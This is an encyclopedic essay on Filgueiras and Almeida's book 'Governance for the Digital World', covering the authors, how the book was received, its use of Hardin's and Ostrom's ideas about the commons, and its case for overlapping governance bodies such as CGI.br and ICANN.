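# "Governance for the Digital World" by Fernando Filgueiras and Virgílio Almeida

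## The book, its authors and its reception

*Governance for the Digital World* is a short academic book by the political scientist Fernando Filgueiras and the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida, both Brazilian. It is about who should make the rules for the internet, large online services, and the software that companies and governments now use to make decisions about people. The authors want governments, companies, civil society and technical experts to share this work through several bodies with overlapping responsibilities. The subtitle, *Neither More State nor More Market*, refers to their view that neither governments nor companies should make the rules alone.

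Palgrave Macmillan released the e-book on 19 October 2020 and the hardcover a day later. The copyright date is 2021, so scholars usually cite the book under that year. The main text is 117 pages long.

The book has five chapters, the first an introduction and the last a conclusion. Chapter 2 compares a utopian picture of the digital world with the actual one, then defines governance. It ends with two questions: how can we use digital technologies to govern, and how can we govern digital technologies? Chapter 3, on governing with technology, covers how public and private organisations reorganise themselves around digital tools and algorithms (the procedures a computer follows to rank, sort or predict), and the risks of doing so. Chapter 4 is about governing the technology itself. It contains most of the book's proposals, which cover the design of institutions, who takes decisions, opening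 algorithms to outside scrutiny and keeping rules up to date as technology changes.

### The authors

Filgueiras earned his doctorate in political science at Iuperj, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, and his earlier books are about democracy and political corruption. When *Governance for the Digital World* appeared, he was teaching public policy at the Getulio Vargas Foundation and at ENAP, the Brazilian government's school of public administration, where he had also directed research. He has since moved to the Federal University of Goiás.

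The profile *Fernando Filgueiras*, on the website of the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE), lists him as affiliate faculty at the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, the affiliation that matters most for the book. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who co-founded the Workshop, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She had shown that people who depend on the same fishery, forest or irrigation system often write and enforce workable rules without a private owner or orders from the state. The book's subtitle clearly resembles the title of her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*.

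Filgueiras also uses Ostrom's method, the Institutional Analysis and Development framework. *Designing data policy and governance for smart cities*, an essay he co-wrote after the book, summarizes it. The analyst picks a situation in which people must decide something together, then lists who takes part, what positions they hold, what each may do, and which outcomes each combination of actions can lead to. The analyst also records how much control each participant has, what each knows, and what each stands to gain or lose. The aim is to trace results back to rules. If one company keeps gaining control of a city's data, for example, some rule about positions, information, or gains and losses probably explains it, and a different rule might change it.

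His empirical work suggests that such changes are difficult. *Designing data governance in Brazil*, a later study that Filgueiras co-wrote, draws on interviews with policymakers in the Brazilian federal government about how they drew up rules for the state's own data. It found that the process was path dependent, meaning that earlier arrangements shaped the new ones and were themselves strengthened. The resulting framework was ambiguous and produced conflict. These findings are relevant to anyone reading Chapter 4 for advice on designing institutions, since designers seldom start from scratch.

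Almeida holds a doctorate in computer science from Vanderbilt University and is professor emeritus at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. He became known for his work in performance modelling, which predicts how a large computer system will behave under load and how much capacity it needs. From February 2011 to November 2015, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Virgilio Almeida*, he was Brazil's national secretary for information technology policy. During those years he also chaired the boards of CEITEC, a state-owned semiconductor company, and of the network that connects the country's universities.

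Two other posts are more relevant to the book. Almeida chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which includes representatives of government, business, civil society and academia, until 2016. In 2014 he also chaired NETmundial, an international meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance. CGI.br organised it with /1Net, a forum of international bodies that help run the internet. By its own account, NETmundial aimed to produce a set of principles and a roadmap. The two-day meeting had 1,480 participants from 97 countries, some of them remote (NETmundial, 2014), and ended with a non-binding joint statement.

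Almeida had spent years running arrangements of the kind the book recommends. That experience gives the argument some practical weight, but it also tied his reputation to the book's conclusions, so the book is best read as a case made by a participant.

Filgueiras and Almeida published a six-page companion article with Francisco Gaetani in the same year as the book, *Digital Governance and the Tragedy of the Commons* (2020), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. With the political scientist Ricardo F. Mendonça, they later wrote *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2023) and *Política dos algoritmos*, whose framework the computer scientist Fabio Kon judged consistent and useful in *Algoritmos que fazem política* (2026).

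### The question and its terms

The central question is how society can create institutions that govern the digital world to society's benefit. Each noun in it needs some unpacking.

Filgueiras and Almeida use "the digital world" to mean more than the internet. It includes layers of communication infrastructure, software, protocols (the shared technical rules by which machines exchange messages), devices and data. It also includes people and organisations, because they see the digital world as a set of power relations among governments, technology companies, civil society and international organisations. The term therefore covers disputes over both false news on social networks and technical standards for mobile phones, though few of the same people could settle both.

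A platform is an online service that connects users and sets the terms on which they deal with one another. In the introduction, Filgueiras and Almeida don't formally define the term but list Amazon, Google, Facebook, Apple, Uber, Twitter, YouTube, Microsoft and Airbnb. The list mixes services with the companies that own them (YouTube belongs to Google), which is harmless in an introduction but would be a problem in drafting a law. In their view, all nine effectively control access to information, services and products across the world. Through algorithms that they own and that users cannot see, the nine also help to set the limits of free expression and the conditions for entering a market.

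The book opens with two views of the digital world. In one, it is a global commons, a shared stock of information and knowledge in spaces beyond any nation's jurisdiction. In the other, it is a set of products and services that a few technology conglomerates and a handful of countries control. Filgueiras and Almeida call the commons view idealistic, and in Chapter 2 they discuss the utopian and the actual digital world under separate headings. They focus on the problems that arise between the two, such as monopolies over information, violations of human rights, cybercrime, extremism and threats to democracy. They connect the ideal to these problems through the ecologist Garrett Hardin's argument about the ruin of shared resources, and treat misinformation and biased algorithms as pollution.

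Filgueiras and Almeida write that people in industrial society gained influence over politics and the economy by making and controlling things, whereas now they gain it by making and controlling information. The large technology companies have turned information into a commodity and built technologies that shape how people behave. Filgueiras and Almeida add, crediting the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that these companies are so entangled with governments that the two form one network of influence.

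This is persuasive as a description of what advertising-funded platforms do, but it goes too far as a statement about a whole era. The authors' own list of layers includes cables, devices and data centres, which are physical things whose owners have some control over the information that passes through them. The introduction also offers no measure for checking whether power has moved from one base to the other. But the argument for new institutions needs only the weaker claim that control of information is now an important source of power and that existing rules handle it badly.

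Filgueiras and Almeida define institutions as formal and informal norms and shared understandings that constrain and prescribe what people do. They cite the political scientist B. Guy Peters, Elinor Ostrom, and James March and Johan Olsen, whose 1984 article revived the study of institutions in political science. The authors add that an institution is a set of organised rules and practices that stays fairly stable as individuals come and go and circumstances change. A court fits this definition because it outlasts its judges. An unwritten habit among engineers also fits if newcomers learn it and keep to it.

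The sources behind this definition explain behaviour somewhat differently. For Ostrom, people craft rules to solve a shared problem, and their behaviour depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose from each action. March and Olsen argue that people follow a rule because it fits their idea of what someone in their position ought to do. The difference affects how one would design an institution for a platform. A regulator following Ostrom might start with fines, rewards and access to information. On March and Olsen's account, a fine alone may produce only outward compliance from a company whose staff see the rule as foreign to their job. Filgueiras and Almeida want both kinds of effect, as they look for norms that become everyday practice among governments, companies and citizens. Combining the two would be difficult when staff believe in a norm that loses the company money.

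Filgueiras and Almeida follow Pierre and Peters (2005), who hold that understanding governance means understanding how state and society relate to each other "in the pursuit of collective interests". To govern is therefore to create an institutional order, including law, that helps people act together and steers them towards results that are good for society. Filgueiras and Almeida insist that the problem is political, meaning that no technical fix or legal code will solve it without some agreement among the parties who hold power.

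Filgueiras and Almeida have a wide range of bodies in mind. They name the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, for their work on models and rules for digital change. They also name ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, and describe it as defining a protocol by which computers exchange information. This is not quite right, because ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses, while a separate community of engineers, the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes most of the protocols. The slip does not harm the argument. The split between the two organisations may even support it, as a good example of governance by several specialised bodies with no authority over them.

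"Governance for the Digital World" is 117 pages long, and Filgueiras and Almeida describe it as theoretical and conceptual. They aim to state the challenges of governing the digital world and the elements that any answer must contain. They say they do not intend to set out completely how it should be governed, and they call their answers "still initial and provocative".

### Reception

Palgrave Macmillan printed three endorsements with the book. Peters, of the University of Pittsburgh, found it enlightening on how the digital world is governed and how that world affects the governance of economy and society. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, called it insightful and constructive and liked its broad idea of institutions as "an ecosystem of relationships". Uri Rosenthal, a former Dutch foreign minister and special envoy for cyber diplomacy, singled out its emphasis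 on the digital commons and its attention to actors other than governments, from small businesses to the media.

Publishers print praise to sell books, and two of these three endorsers have a connection to the book or its subject. The authors take their definitions of institution and governance partly from Peters. Cerf was at the time a vice president of Google, one of the companies whose power the book is about. His warm recommendation may be a sign that the book is fair, or equally that its proposals did not look very threatening from inside a platform.

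The anthropologist Rafael Evangelista (2021) wrote a full review for the Brazilian site *Outras Palavras*, published on 13 January 2021. It seems to be the only independent review of the book. Evangelista places the book in the period after 2016, when the election of Donald Trump, the Brexit referendum and the Cambridge Analytica scandal turned platform regulation from a taboo into something close to a consensus, although people still disagreed about how to regulate. China had shown that a state can dictate terms to technology companies, but its citizens still live with surveillance and discriminatory algorithms, and liberal democracies are unlikely to copy its model. In Evangelista's view, the book responds to the need for a different model. He rejects the idea that it is merely a compromise between state and market, because the authors build on firm commitments to human rights, real opportunities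 for everyone and common goods.

His verdict is strongly favourable. He finds the proposals specific and mature, citing the treatment of algorithmic transparency as an example. He adds that the chapters can be read independently, and recommends Chapter 2 to readers interested in concepts, Chapter 3 to specialists in digital public policy and Chapter 4 to those who think about the future of internet governance. He offers little criticism, but notes in passing that the authors do not discuss civil society groups that take money from the companies they are supposed to monitor.

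Evangelista's word "mature" seems inconsistent with the authors' own "initial". The two judgements can be reconciled, because Evangelista illustrates his with a single topic, for which Chapter 4 does list concrete requirements, while the authors were speaking of the governance of the digital world as a whole. For that wider subject, the authors' more modest judgement is the safer one to accept.

Evangelista also had a connection to the subject. In a candidacy letter that CGI.br (2023) published, he states that he had sat on the committee since 2020 as the elected representative of the scientific and technical community. He was therefore a member when he wrote the review, which praises the committee as a Brazilian success. Almeida had chaired it until 2016. Nothing suggests that this connection decided Evangelista's verdict, and as a researcher on surveillance and technology at the State University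 of Campinas, he is well qualified to judge the book. But he was already sympathetic to its general approach before he read it.

There is little evidence of wider scholarly use. The smart-cities essay cites the book for the ideas that digital tools put machines between citizens and their government, that the data behind public services should count as digital commons, and that careless use of such data can exclude people and create new risks for public bodies. These citations show which of the book's ideas were useful in later research on cities, but because Filgueiras co-wrote the essay, they do not show that other scholars have adopted those ideas.

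## The digital world as a shared resource

In *Governance for the Digital World*, Filgueiras and Almeida call knowledge and information the main capital of the digital world, which people and organisations share. Misinformation, targeted political advertising, extremist videos and biased algorithms damage this capital, so society needs rules that bring many parties to act together. The authors take this reasoning from an article by Garrett Hardin, which they call "an inspiring metaphor".

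### Hardin's pasture and Hardin's stream

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that other herds need, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so the owner's part is only a fraction of −1. He therefore gains by adding the animal. Every herdsman has the same reason to add one animal, and then another, until the pasture is ruined.

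The same reasoning applies to pollution, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin's examples are sewage, chemicals, fumes and, closer to the book's concerns, unpleasant advertising signs. Each polluter dumps waste because their share of the cost it imposes is less than the cost of cleaning it.

Hardin thought that private property, or something like it, could save a pasture. But nobody can easily fence air or water, so he thought pollution called for coercive laws, or for taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. He even thought that private property encouraged pollution, since a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream may see no reason not to muddy the water. The coercion he had in mind was "mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Filgueiras and Almeida chose the pollution half of Hardin's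 argument, which leads to laws and taxes, and this is awkward for a book subtitled *Neither More State nor More Market*.

### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom's research offers a way out. An essay in Scientific American for the fiftieth anniversary of Hardin's article explains the mistake that she and others found in it. Hardin described a pasture with no rules, whereas the members of a real commons share a resource on terms they have set. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) reports that Hardin accepted this in 1998 and narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons".

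Ostrom compared communities in Japan, Switzerland, Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere, and drew eight design principles from those that had managed a shared resource successfully:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
2. The rules fit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules help to make them.
4. Someone monitors the resource and its users.
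5. Penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Members have an accessible way to settle disputes.
7. Higher authorities recognise the members' right to organise themselves.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, smaller organisations sit within larger ones.

In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom added that people who can simply talk to one another harvest less and jointly earn more than game theory predicts. She also cited large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world, which cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage resources better than users do. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox and colleagues, 2010) examined 91 studies and found the eight principles well supported, but reworded some.

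Ostrom found that self-management by users works in some settings and fails in others, and her seventh principle requires a government willing to allow it. Her work supports the book's claim that state and market are not the only options, but it does not show that a third option would work in the digital world.

### A worked example

Suppose ten platforms can each gain 10 units by promoting sensational content (this example is not from the book). Each platform that does so causes 30 units of damage, perhaps by making people trust everything online a little less, and all ten platforms share that damage equally.

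A platform acting alone gains 10 and loses 3, for a net of +7. If all ten act, each gains 10 but loses 3 for every platform, or 30 in total, for a net of −20. A platform that stopped alone would give up 10 to avoid losing 3, and would end at −27 instead of −20. All ten would be better off with an agreement to stop, backed by monitoring and penalties of the kind Ostrom described.

Now let the public bear 27 of each 30, so that the platforms together bear only 3.

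| Who bears each 30 of damage | One platform acts alone: its net result | All ten act: net result for each | All ten act: loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms bear all 30 | +7 | −20 | 0 |
| Platforms bear 3, the public bears 27 | +9.7 | +7 | 270 |

The total harm is the same, but an agreement to stop would now leave each platform 7 worse off. With these numbers, the platforms have no common interest in restraint once they bear less than a third of the damage. The remaining problem is harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. The usual remedy is a tax, liability for damages or a legal limit imposed from outside the group. Here, any charge above 9.7 per platform would remove the temptation.

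The second case probably fits social networks better. Evangelista describes misinformation as a by-product of the attention economy, in which sensational material attracts clicks and the large platforms make money from them. If so, rules that the platforms agree among themselves will do little. Filgueiras and Almeida can answer that they want the public represented where decisions are made, which would turn the outsiders into members, but this works only if the public's representatives can bind the companies.

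### Is it pollution?

The example depends on the assumption that the content does damage. A chemist can measure the sewage in a river, but people disagree about which political messages are harmful, and a targeted advertisement may tell a voter something true and useful. Any body that limits this kind of pollution will have to make political judgements. Filgueiras and Almeida would accept that, since they treat governance as a political problem, but the comparison with sewage makes those judgements look easier than they are.

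Biased algorithms fit the comparison with a shared resource worst. The book's introduction mentions software that estimates the future risk posed by prisoners, and courts that have used such predictions in sentencing. If the software wrongly rates a prisoner as dangerous, the harm falls on that prisoner, and a right of appeal would probably help more than a rule about shared resources. Biased systems plausibly also reduce everyone's trust in public decisions, but in that case the shared resource is trust rather than the digital world.

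Almeida seems aware that the comparison has limits. In the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's interview *Virgilio Almeida on Creating Spaces to Build Digital Governance Futures*, he draws parallels between the environmental and digital commons, but stresses that several disciplines must work together to avoid applying familiar and perhaps outdated mechanisms to new problems.

### What can run out

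Economists call digital files non-rival goods because one person can download a file and leave it available for the next. Overuse cannot deplete a non-rival good the way overgrazing depletes a pasture.

Greco and Floridi (2004) considered this difficulty in *The tragedy of the digital commons*, sixteen years before the book. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman had found that about 70% of users of the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files, while 1% of the sharing computers supplied about half of all answers, and they called this a tragedy of the digital commons. Greco and Floridi objected that free riders destroy nothing, so the network merely misses a chance to improve. Free riders do leave the files intact, but they can still harm the network, because Adar and Huberman had also found that heavy demand overloaded the few computers that did share.

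In Greco and Floridi's version of the tragedy, users take as much bandwidth (the capacity of a connection) as they can get, which slows the network for everyone, and they pollute it with unwanted data. Junk messages apparently made up more than 45% of email traffic at the time, and America Online was blocking 780 million of them a day. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can also fill the network with its copies. Following Hardin, who blamed pollution on population, Greco and Floridi feared that closing the gap between those with and without internet access would make these problems worse by bringing more people online.

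Filgueiras and Almeida instead blame the power of companies and governments. This better explains the pollutants they list, since the reach of a political advertisement depends more on who pays for it and who selects its audience than on how many people are online. They also look for institutions to deal with the problem, whereas Greco and Floridi proposed no solution and called for a new ethics of the digital environment. But the earlier article is more exact about what is scarce.

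Later work offers two further candidates, the first of which is the labour of upkeep. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020), in *Digital commons*, accept that digital resources are in no danger of overuse, but note that they can still suffer from pollution, such as vandalism and false facts on Wikipedia, and from a shortage of contributions. Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, reach a similar view from three projects that share road images, alarm data from a research facility, and Swedish job advertisements. The data do not run out, but the people who check and update them have limited time, which Linåker and Runeson call "brain time". They argue that demand for it grows as more people use the data. An open dataset usually needs more helpers as well as more users.

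Trust is the other candidate, and it suits the book's examples better. Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, built a computer simulation in which a population shares a stock of trust, T, between 0 and 1. It changes over time as follows:

dT/dt = a·G·(1 − T) − b·M·T

G is the average attention people give to credible content, M is the average attention they give to misinformation, and a and b are the strengths of repair and harm. If attention stays fixed, trust settles where repair and harm balance, at T = aG/(aG + bM). If both kinds of content get equal attention and harm is three times as strong as repair, trust settles at one quarter.

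In the full simulation, attention changes. Low trust makes credible information harder to process, so people turn to misinformation, which lowers trust further. When Malhotra added a temporary surge of misinformation, trust in the simulated population fell and tended to stay lower.

The simulation contains no measurements of real people's trust, and the downward spiral follows largely from the rules Malhotra wrote into it. Malhotra also notes that neither Hardin nor Ostrom applied this reasoning to trust. Even so, Malhotra's argument gives Filgueiras and Almeida a good answer to the objection about copying, because everyone online depends on trust and one party's conduct can reduce it for the rest. However, only trust in reliable sources is worth protecting, and a fall in trust in a dishonest website is a gain.

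Attention itself is harder to classify. It runs out, but each person has a separate supply, which Malhotra models as a private budget. It resembles a shared resource only from the perspective of the platforms that compete for it.

### Private owners

Companies own much of the digital world, which is why Fortune (2018) called the commons analogy imperfect. It argued that social networks are neither fully public nor unmanaged, and that users, who provide their data in exchange for access, have no say in running them. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder define digital commons more narrowly than the book does, as resources that people share in ways that prevent private capture and let everyone build on them. This definition covers Wikipedia and free software but not a Facebook feed. The World Economic Forum's *The case for the digital commons* (2021) likewise lists internet protocols, open-source software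 and Wikipedia as the parts that already work as commons.

The best reply is to distinguish the services from the information that flows through them. In Evangelista's reading of the book, the commons is a resource that public and private parties produce together by interacting online. Hardin's factory owner is a useful comparison, because owning the riverbank does not make the water downstream private. YouTube would be a factory, and the public's stock of knowledge would be the stream. The comparison is convincing for misinformation, which spreads far beyond the service where it first appears. But it leaves users with less power than Ostrom's farmers, who could change their own irrigation rules. Users who dislike how a platform ranks videos can only complain or leave.

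*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that England's common lands were stolen rather than ruined by overuse. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder date the start of this process, known as enclosure, to the 13th century, and describe how it turned most common land into private property. Enclosure seems a better parallel than overgrazing for much of what Filgueiras and Almeida say about technology companies' control of information, because Hardin's herdsmen are all equals and none of them controls access to the pasture. If enclosure is the main problem, rules against careless use will not be enough, and governance must also address who controls access.

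### Billions of users

Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries, and most of her cases were communities whose members could know one another. Technology and Society's *Technology for Collective Action* suggests that her principles best suit small, local, physical resources, and cites the Kyoto Protocol's failure to cut carbon dioxide emissions as a sign that they do not scale well. The Scientific American essay treats the question of scale as open.

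One reply is to draw the boundary around contributors instead of users. Anyone may read Wikipedia, but those who edit it must follow its rules. Another reply is that the billions of users already belong to smaller groups. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) traces research of this kind from Peter Kollock's study of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, to work on how players of *World of Warcraft* divide their loot. *Governing Misinformation in Everyday Knowledge Commons* collects ten case studies of communities, online and offline, that deal with questions of truth and credibility themselves. These examples show that groups can govern their own parts of the digital world, but they don't show that groups can govern what passes between those parts.

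Zhou and Ianchenko offer the most relevant evidence, because they apply Ostrom's principles to pollution. They compare the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, with the international trade in electronic waste. In Linux, the pollutant is bad code. About 6,773 people contribute in a year, and maintainers, who are volunteers or employees, must approve every change before it goes on to further layers of review. Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 email threads about rejected changes and counted 22 suggested fixes and 12 rejections for bad faith. Penalties can be much harsher than rejection, as in 2021, when Linux leaders banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there submitted bugs on purpose.

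The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has 191 parties but no body to enforce it, and in 2013 more than half of the parties failed to report harmonised statistics. Results were better where local arrangements had real power. In the Netherlands, producers and municipalities jointly evaluate the system, and in Brazil, recycling cooperatives negotiate prices and logistics directly with buyers.

Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Zhou and Ianchenko infer the success of Linux from its wide use without measuring how many bugs its rules keep out. Linux also has an advantage over social networks because a maintainer must approve every change before it enters the kernel, while most posts go online first and are reviewed later, if at all. The comparison does support the eighth principle, that large systems need layers of organisation with working connections between them. Filgueiras and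 Almeida rely on a similar idea when they propose several overlapping decision-making centres for the digital world.

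## Overlapping institutions instead of state or market control

Filgueiras and Almeida propose several overlapping decision-making centres because they distrust the two simpler answers rejected in their subtitle, *Neither More State nor More Market*.

### What the subtitle rejects

Giving the state more power over the digital world could lead to surveillance and authoritarian control. Governments collect personal data when they move services online, which Evangelista notes makes them look more like platforms. Officials can also use the records from a family's benefit claim to monitor that family. The introduction to *Governance for the Digital World* mentions government algorithms used in immigration and refugee cases, in decisions about whom the police should scrutinise, and in the search for children at risk of sexual exploitation. Filgueiras and Almeida recognise that such tools can protect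 people, but find them hard to oversee without better rules.

Leaving more to the market would do nothing about monopolies over information. Evangelista adds that platforms gather enough data to predict and change how people behave. Self-regulation offers weak protection because companies have little reason to write rules that lower their own profits.

State and corporate power can also reinforce each other. Evangelista recalls Edward Snowden's revelations that governments and large companies colluded in surveillance. A law that only shifted power between them would not stop such cooperation.

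Evangelista denies that the book seeks a midpoint between state and market control. In his reading, Filgueiras and Almeida see the present relationship between liberal democracies and technology companies, with its timid regulation, as a threat to democracy, and he compares the book in this respect to Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He is right about the book's aim, but a compromise could also serve it. A better reason to agree with him is that Filgueiras and Almeida want citizens' groups and technical experts to take part in decisions, whereas a compromise would divide those decisions between ministers and executives.

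### Polycentric, multistakeholder and collaborative governance

A polycentric arrangement has many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and colleague, developed the idea in 1961 with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren to describe American metropolitan areas, where many local governments work side by side. They added that such centres form a system only to the extent that they take account of each other. The centres may compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or turn to a central mechanism, such as a court, to settle conflicts.

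In *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom describes testing the idea on police departments. She and her colleagues studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services to the same citizens. Their results did not support reformers' belief that having many departments in one area was less efficient than having few. The finding may not apply to platforms, though, because a platform can serve most of the world at once, while a police department serves a limited territory.

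Kohalyk's reading notes on a later book about data governance list three features of polycentric governance according to the Ostroms' followers, the Bloomington School: several partly autonomous centres, a single system of rules, and an unplanned order that emerges through competition. The shared rules are necessary because independent regulators who issue contradictory orders do not form a system.

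Multistakeholder governance concerns who has a seat inside an institution, or in the description from Kohalyk's notes, many constituencies within a single body. A world internet agency with seats for governments, companies and civil society would be multistakeholder, but as a single body it would not be polycentric. Governance can also be polycentric without being multistakeholder, as it would be if twenty ministries negotiated as equals.

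In collaborative governance, public and private actors make decisions together and help carry them out, so a company that only answers a consultation is not collaborating in this sense. Evangelista says that Filgueiras and Almeida think giving every sector a seat is not enough without elements of collaboration. They want both within a polycentric structure.

### The design in Chapter 4

Chapter 4 starts with the design of institutions. Evangelista reports that Filgueiras and Almeida draw on a large literature to set out the conditions for collaboration, and that they trust people from different cultures to reach agreements without handing decisions to technocrats. He adds his own examples of international forums that include several sectors, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Vaccine Alliance, though he considers neither free of problems. Even well-known forums of this kind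 do not always last; the UN replaced the commission in 2013.

"Governance for the Digital World" proposes decision-making without a central authority, in which processes overlap and organisations at several levels deal with related parts of the same question. Evangelista's example is 5G, the mobile phone standard. Equipment makers must agree on technical standards, but their products must also obey rules on radio frequencies. Overlap can allow one body to catch another's mistake, but it can also cause delay, since each body may wait for the others.

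Overlapping bodies therefore need coordination. In an article on how to assess digital governance, Almeida describes such governance as a "distributed and coordinated ecosystem" that should align policies on the internet, platforms, AI, connected devices and cybersecurity. These policies are difficult to align without putting one body in charge of the others.

Brazil's digital transformation strategy, E-Digital, shows how coordination can turn into control. The government launched it in 2018 with about 100 planned actions. De Magalhães Santos (2022), in *Brazil’s over-centralised governance of digital transformation*, found that a committee of ministries under the Presidency held most of the power. Companies, scientists and civil society sat on a separate council that could only advise, and the committee chose the council's members. By 2021, 23 actions were complete, 60 were in progress and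 17 had not started.

De Magalhães Santos argues that excluding outsiders could harm the strategy's results. The figures alone cannot show this, because there is no decentralised version of E-Digital to compare them with. De Magalhães Santos also rejects radical decentralisation, since digital policy needs some hierarchy and unity alongside diversity. Filgueiras and Almeida need something close to this balance, but it remains unclear how much hierarchy a system can contain and still be polycentric.

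The chapter also covers adaptive capacity, the ability to revise rules as technology changes. A speaker at IGF (2022), the United Nations' forum on internet governance, argues that complex systems such as the internet need agile institutions. A polycentric system can adapt more easily because one regulator can try a rule and others can copy it if it works, though they can learn from the trial only if someone measures the results.

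A book that urges caution about the market needs to distinguish self-governance from corporate self-regulation. The two differ only if users and others affected by a platform's rules have a real say in them, since much of the harm from those rules may fall on outsiders.

### CGI.br and the Marco Civil

CGI.br, the internet committee that Almeida chaired, is the most relevant test of the proposal. Evangelista dates its creation to the 1990s and its present form to the 2000s. Nine of its 21 members come from government. The committee is a multistakeholder body, but a polycentric system must also include the regulators, courts and legislators around it.

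Evangelista considers the committee extremely important to the creation of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and companies. In 2009 the committee published ten principles for the internet, including privacy, freedom of expression and network neutrality, the rule that network operators should treat all traffic alike. The Ministry of Justice then ran online consultations on a draft law, which Congress later passed. The law requires the president to consult both the committee and Anatel, the telecoms regulator, before issuing a decree on exceptions to neutrality.

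The Marco Civil partly supports the book's argument. A committee with members from several sectors helped shape the law, which, as Evangelista notes, experts around the world praised. But the committee could not make its principles binding, so Congress had to. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected platforms too broadly from liability for what users post. The Marco Civil is thus a good example of several centres correcting one another, although state institutions made the final decisions.

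It is also only one success, and Evangelista, who sat on the committee when he praised it, does not compare it with a law that a ministry drafted alone. The committee may have agreed more easily because it was stating principles and did not have to impose fines.

### ICANN and the protocols

The book's introduction wrongly credits ICANN with defining a protocol, perhaps because ICANN maintains the official lists of the numbers and codes that protocols use. The internet's basic protocols are older than ICANN, which was founded in 1998.

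The split between ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force is an example of polycentric governance. Engineers can revise a protocol without asking ICANN, and each of the five regional registries can set its own policy for distributing addresses to networks. The bodies still depend on one another because a computer needs a protocol, an address and usually a name to be reachable.

ICANN also shows that a private organisation can impose binding duties. Companies that sell or manage most types of domain names must sign contracts with it, and a seller that breaks its contract can lose the right to register names. The United States government supervised part of ICANN's work under a contract until 2016, but the system kept running afterwards.

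ICANN's model would be hard to copy for misinformation. ICANN has leverage because a new ending such as ".shop" works across the internet only if ICANN's central list includes it. A video platform needs no comparable permission to recommend a video. ICANN also relies on courts to uphold its contracts, so even its model depends indirectly on the state.

### Power, accountability and enforcement

Evangelista sees participants' very unequal resources as a central problem of multistakeholder governance. Overlapping bodies can make this worse. Suppose ten bodies discuss rules for platforms, and a company employs forty policy specialists while a consumer group employs two (the numbers are invented). The company can send four people to each body, but the consumer group will have no representative at eight of them.

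Filgueiras and Almeida could reply that a single body would let the company's forty specialists concentrate on one place, while a group with no influence in one of several bodies can try another. That is fair, but companies can also look for the body most favorable to them. Public money for poorer participants and a fixed number of votes for each sector would probably reduce the gap more than changing the number of bodies.

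Some watchdogs also depend on the companies they watch. Evangelista describes many civil society organisations in the European Union that take money from technology companies and lobby for them. The book does not address this problem, which is a serious omission, since such a group can occupy a civil society seat while speaking for a company. Separate centres limit the damage because a company would have to win over several of them, but a rich company may be able to do that. Requiring participants to disclose their funding and withdraw from decisions that affect their donors would be a more direct remedy.

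It may also be unclear who is responsible for a failure. If a dangerous product stays on sale online, the marketplace can blame a weak technical standard, the standards body can blame the regulator, and the regulator can blame its lack of powers. The best solution is to make a named body responsible for each task and let a court or ombudsman hear complaints about gaps between these responsibilities. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues allowed for central mechanisms of this kind. "Without central authority" should therefore mean that no single body makes all the decisions, which still allows for a shared court or ombudsman.

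Enforcement is the hardest objection. Voluntary rules work while participants value their reputation or need each other, but a platform that profits from breaking a rule may keep breaking it despite criticism. Fines, compulsory inspections and orders to stop normally require a state. Filgueiras and Almeida's design can accommodate this, since a state can be one centre among several and still have powers the others lack. But a law that gives a regulator new powers to punish does add more state, and in that case the subtitle is better read as a warning against state control than as a literal description of the proposal.

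### Research since 2024

Later research has used polycentric governance more to describe the digital world than to prescribe improvements to it. In *Global digital data governance*, Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte (2024) collected studies of data protection, disinformation, blockchains and AI. They argue that a polycentric approach highlights many centres of power and the connections between them. They also find that access to data is highly unequal and that much data governance lacks adequate democratic control. In the conclusion, they stress that polycentric perspectives do not form a single analytical approach or set of prescriptions.

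A chapter by Wenlong Li and Dan Yang covers cross-border enforcement of data protection law in the European Union, including seven investigations by national authorities into Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in 2021 and 2022. Having seven authorities examine one company could be wasteful or a useful safeguard. To judge which, one would need to know whether the authorities shared evidence and whether the company changed its conduct.

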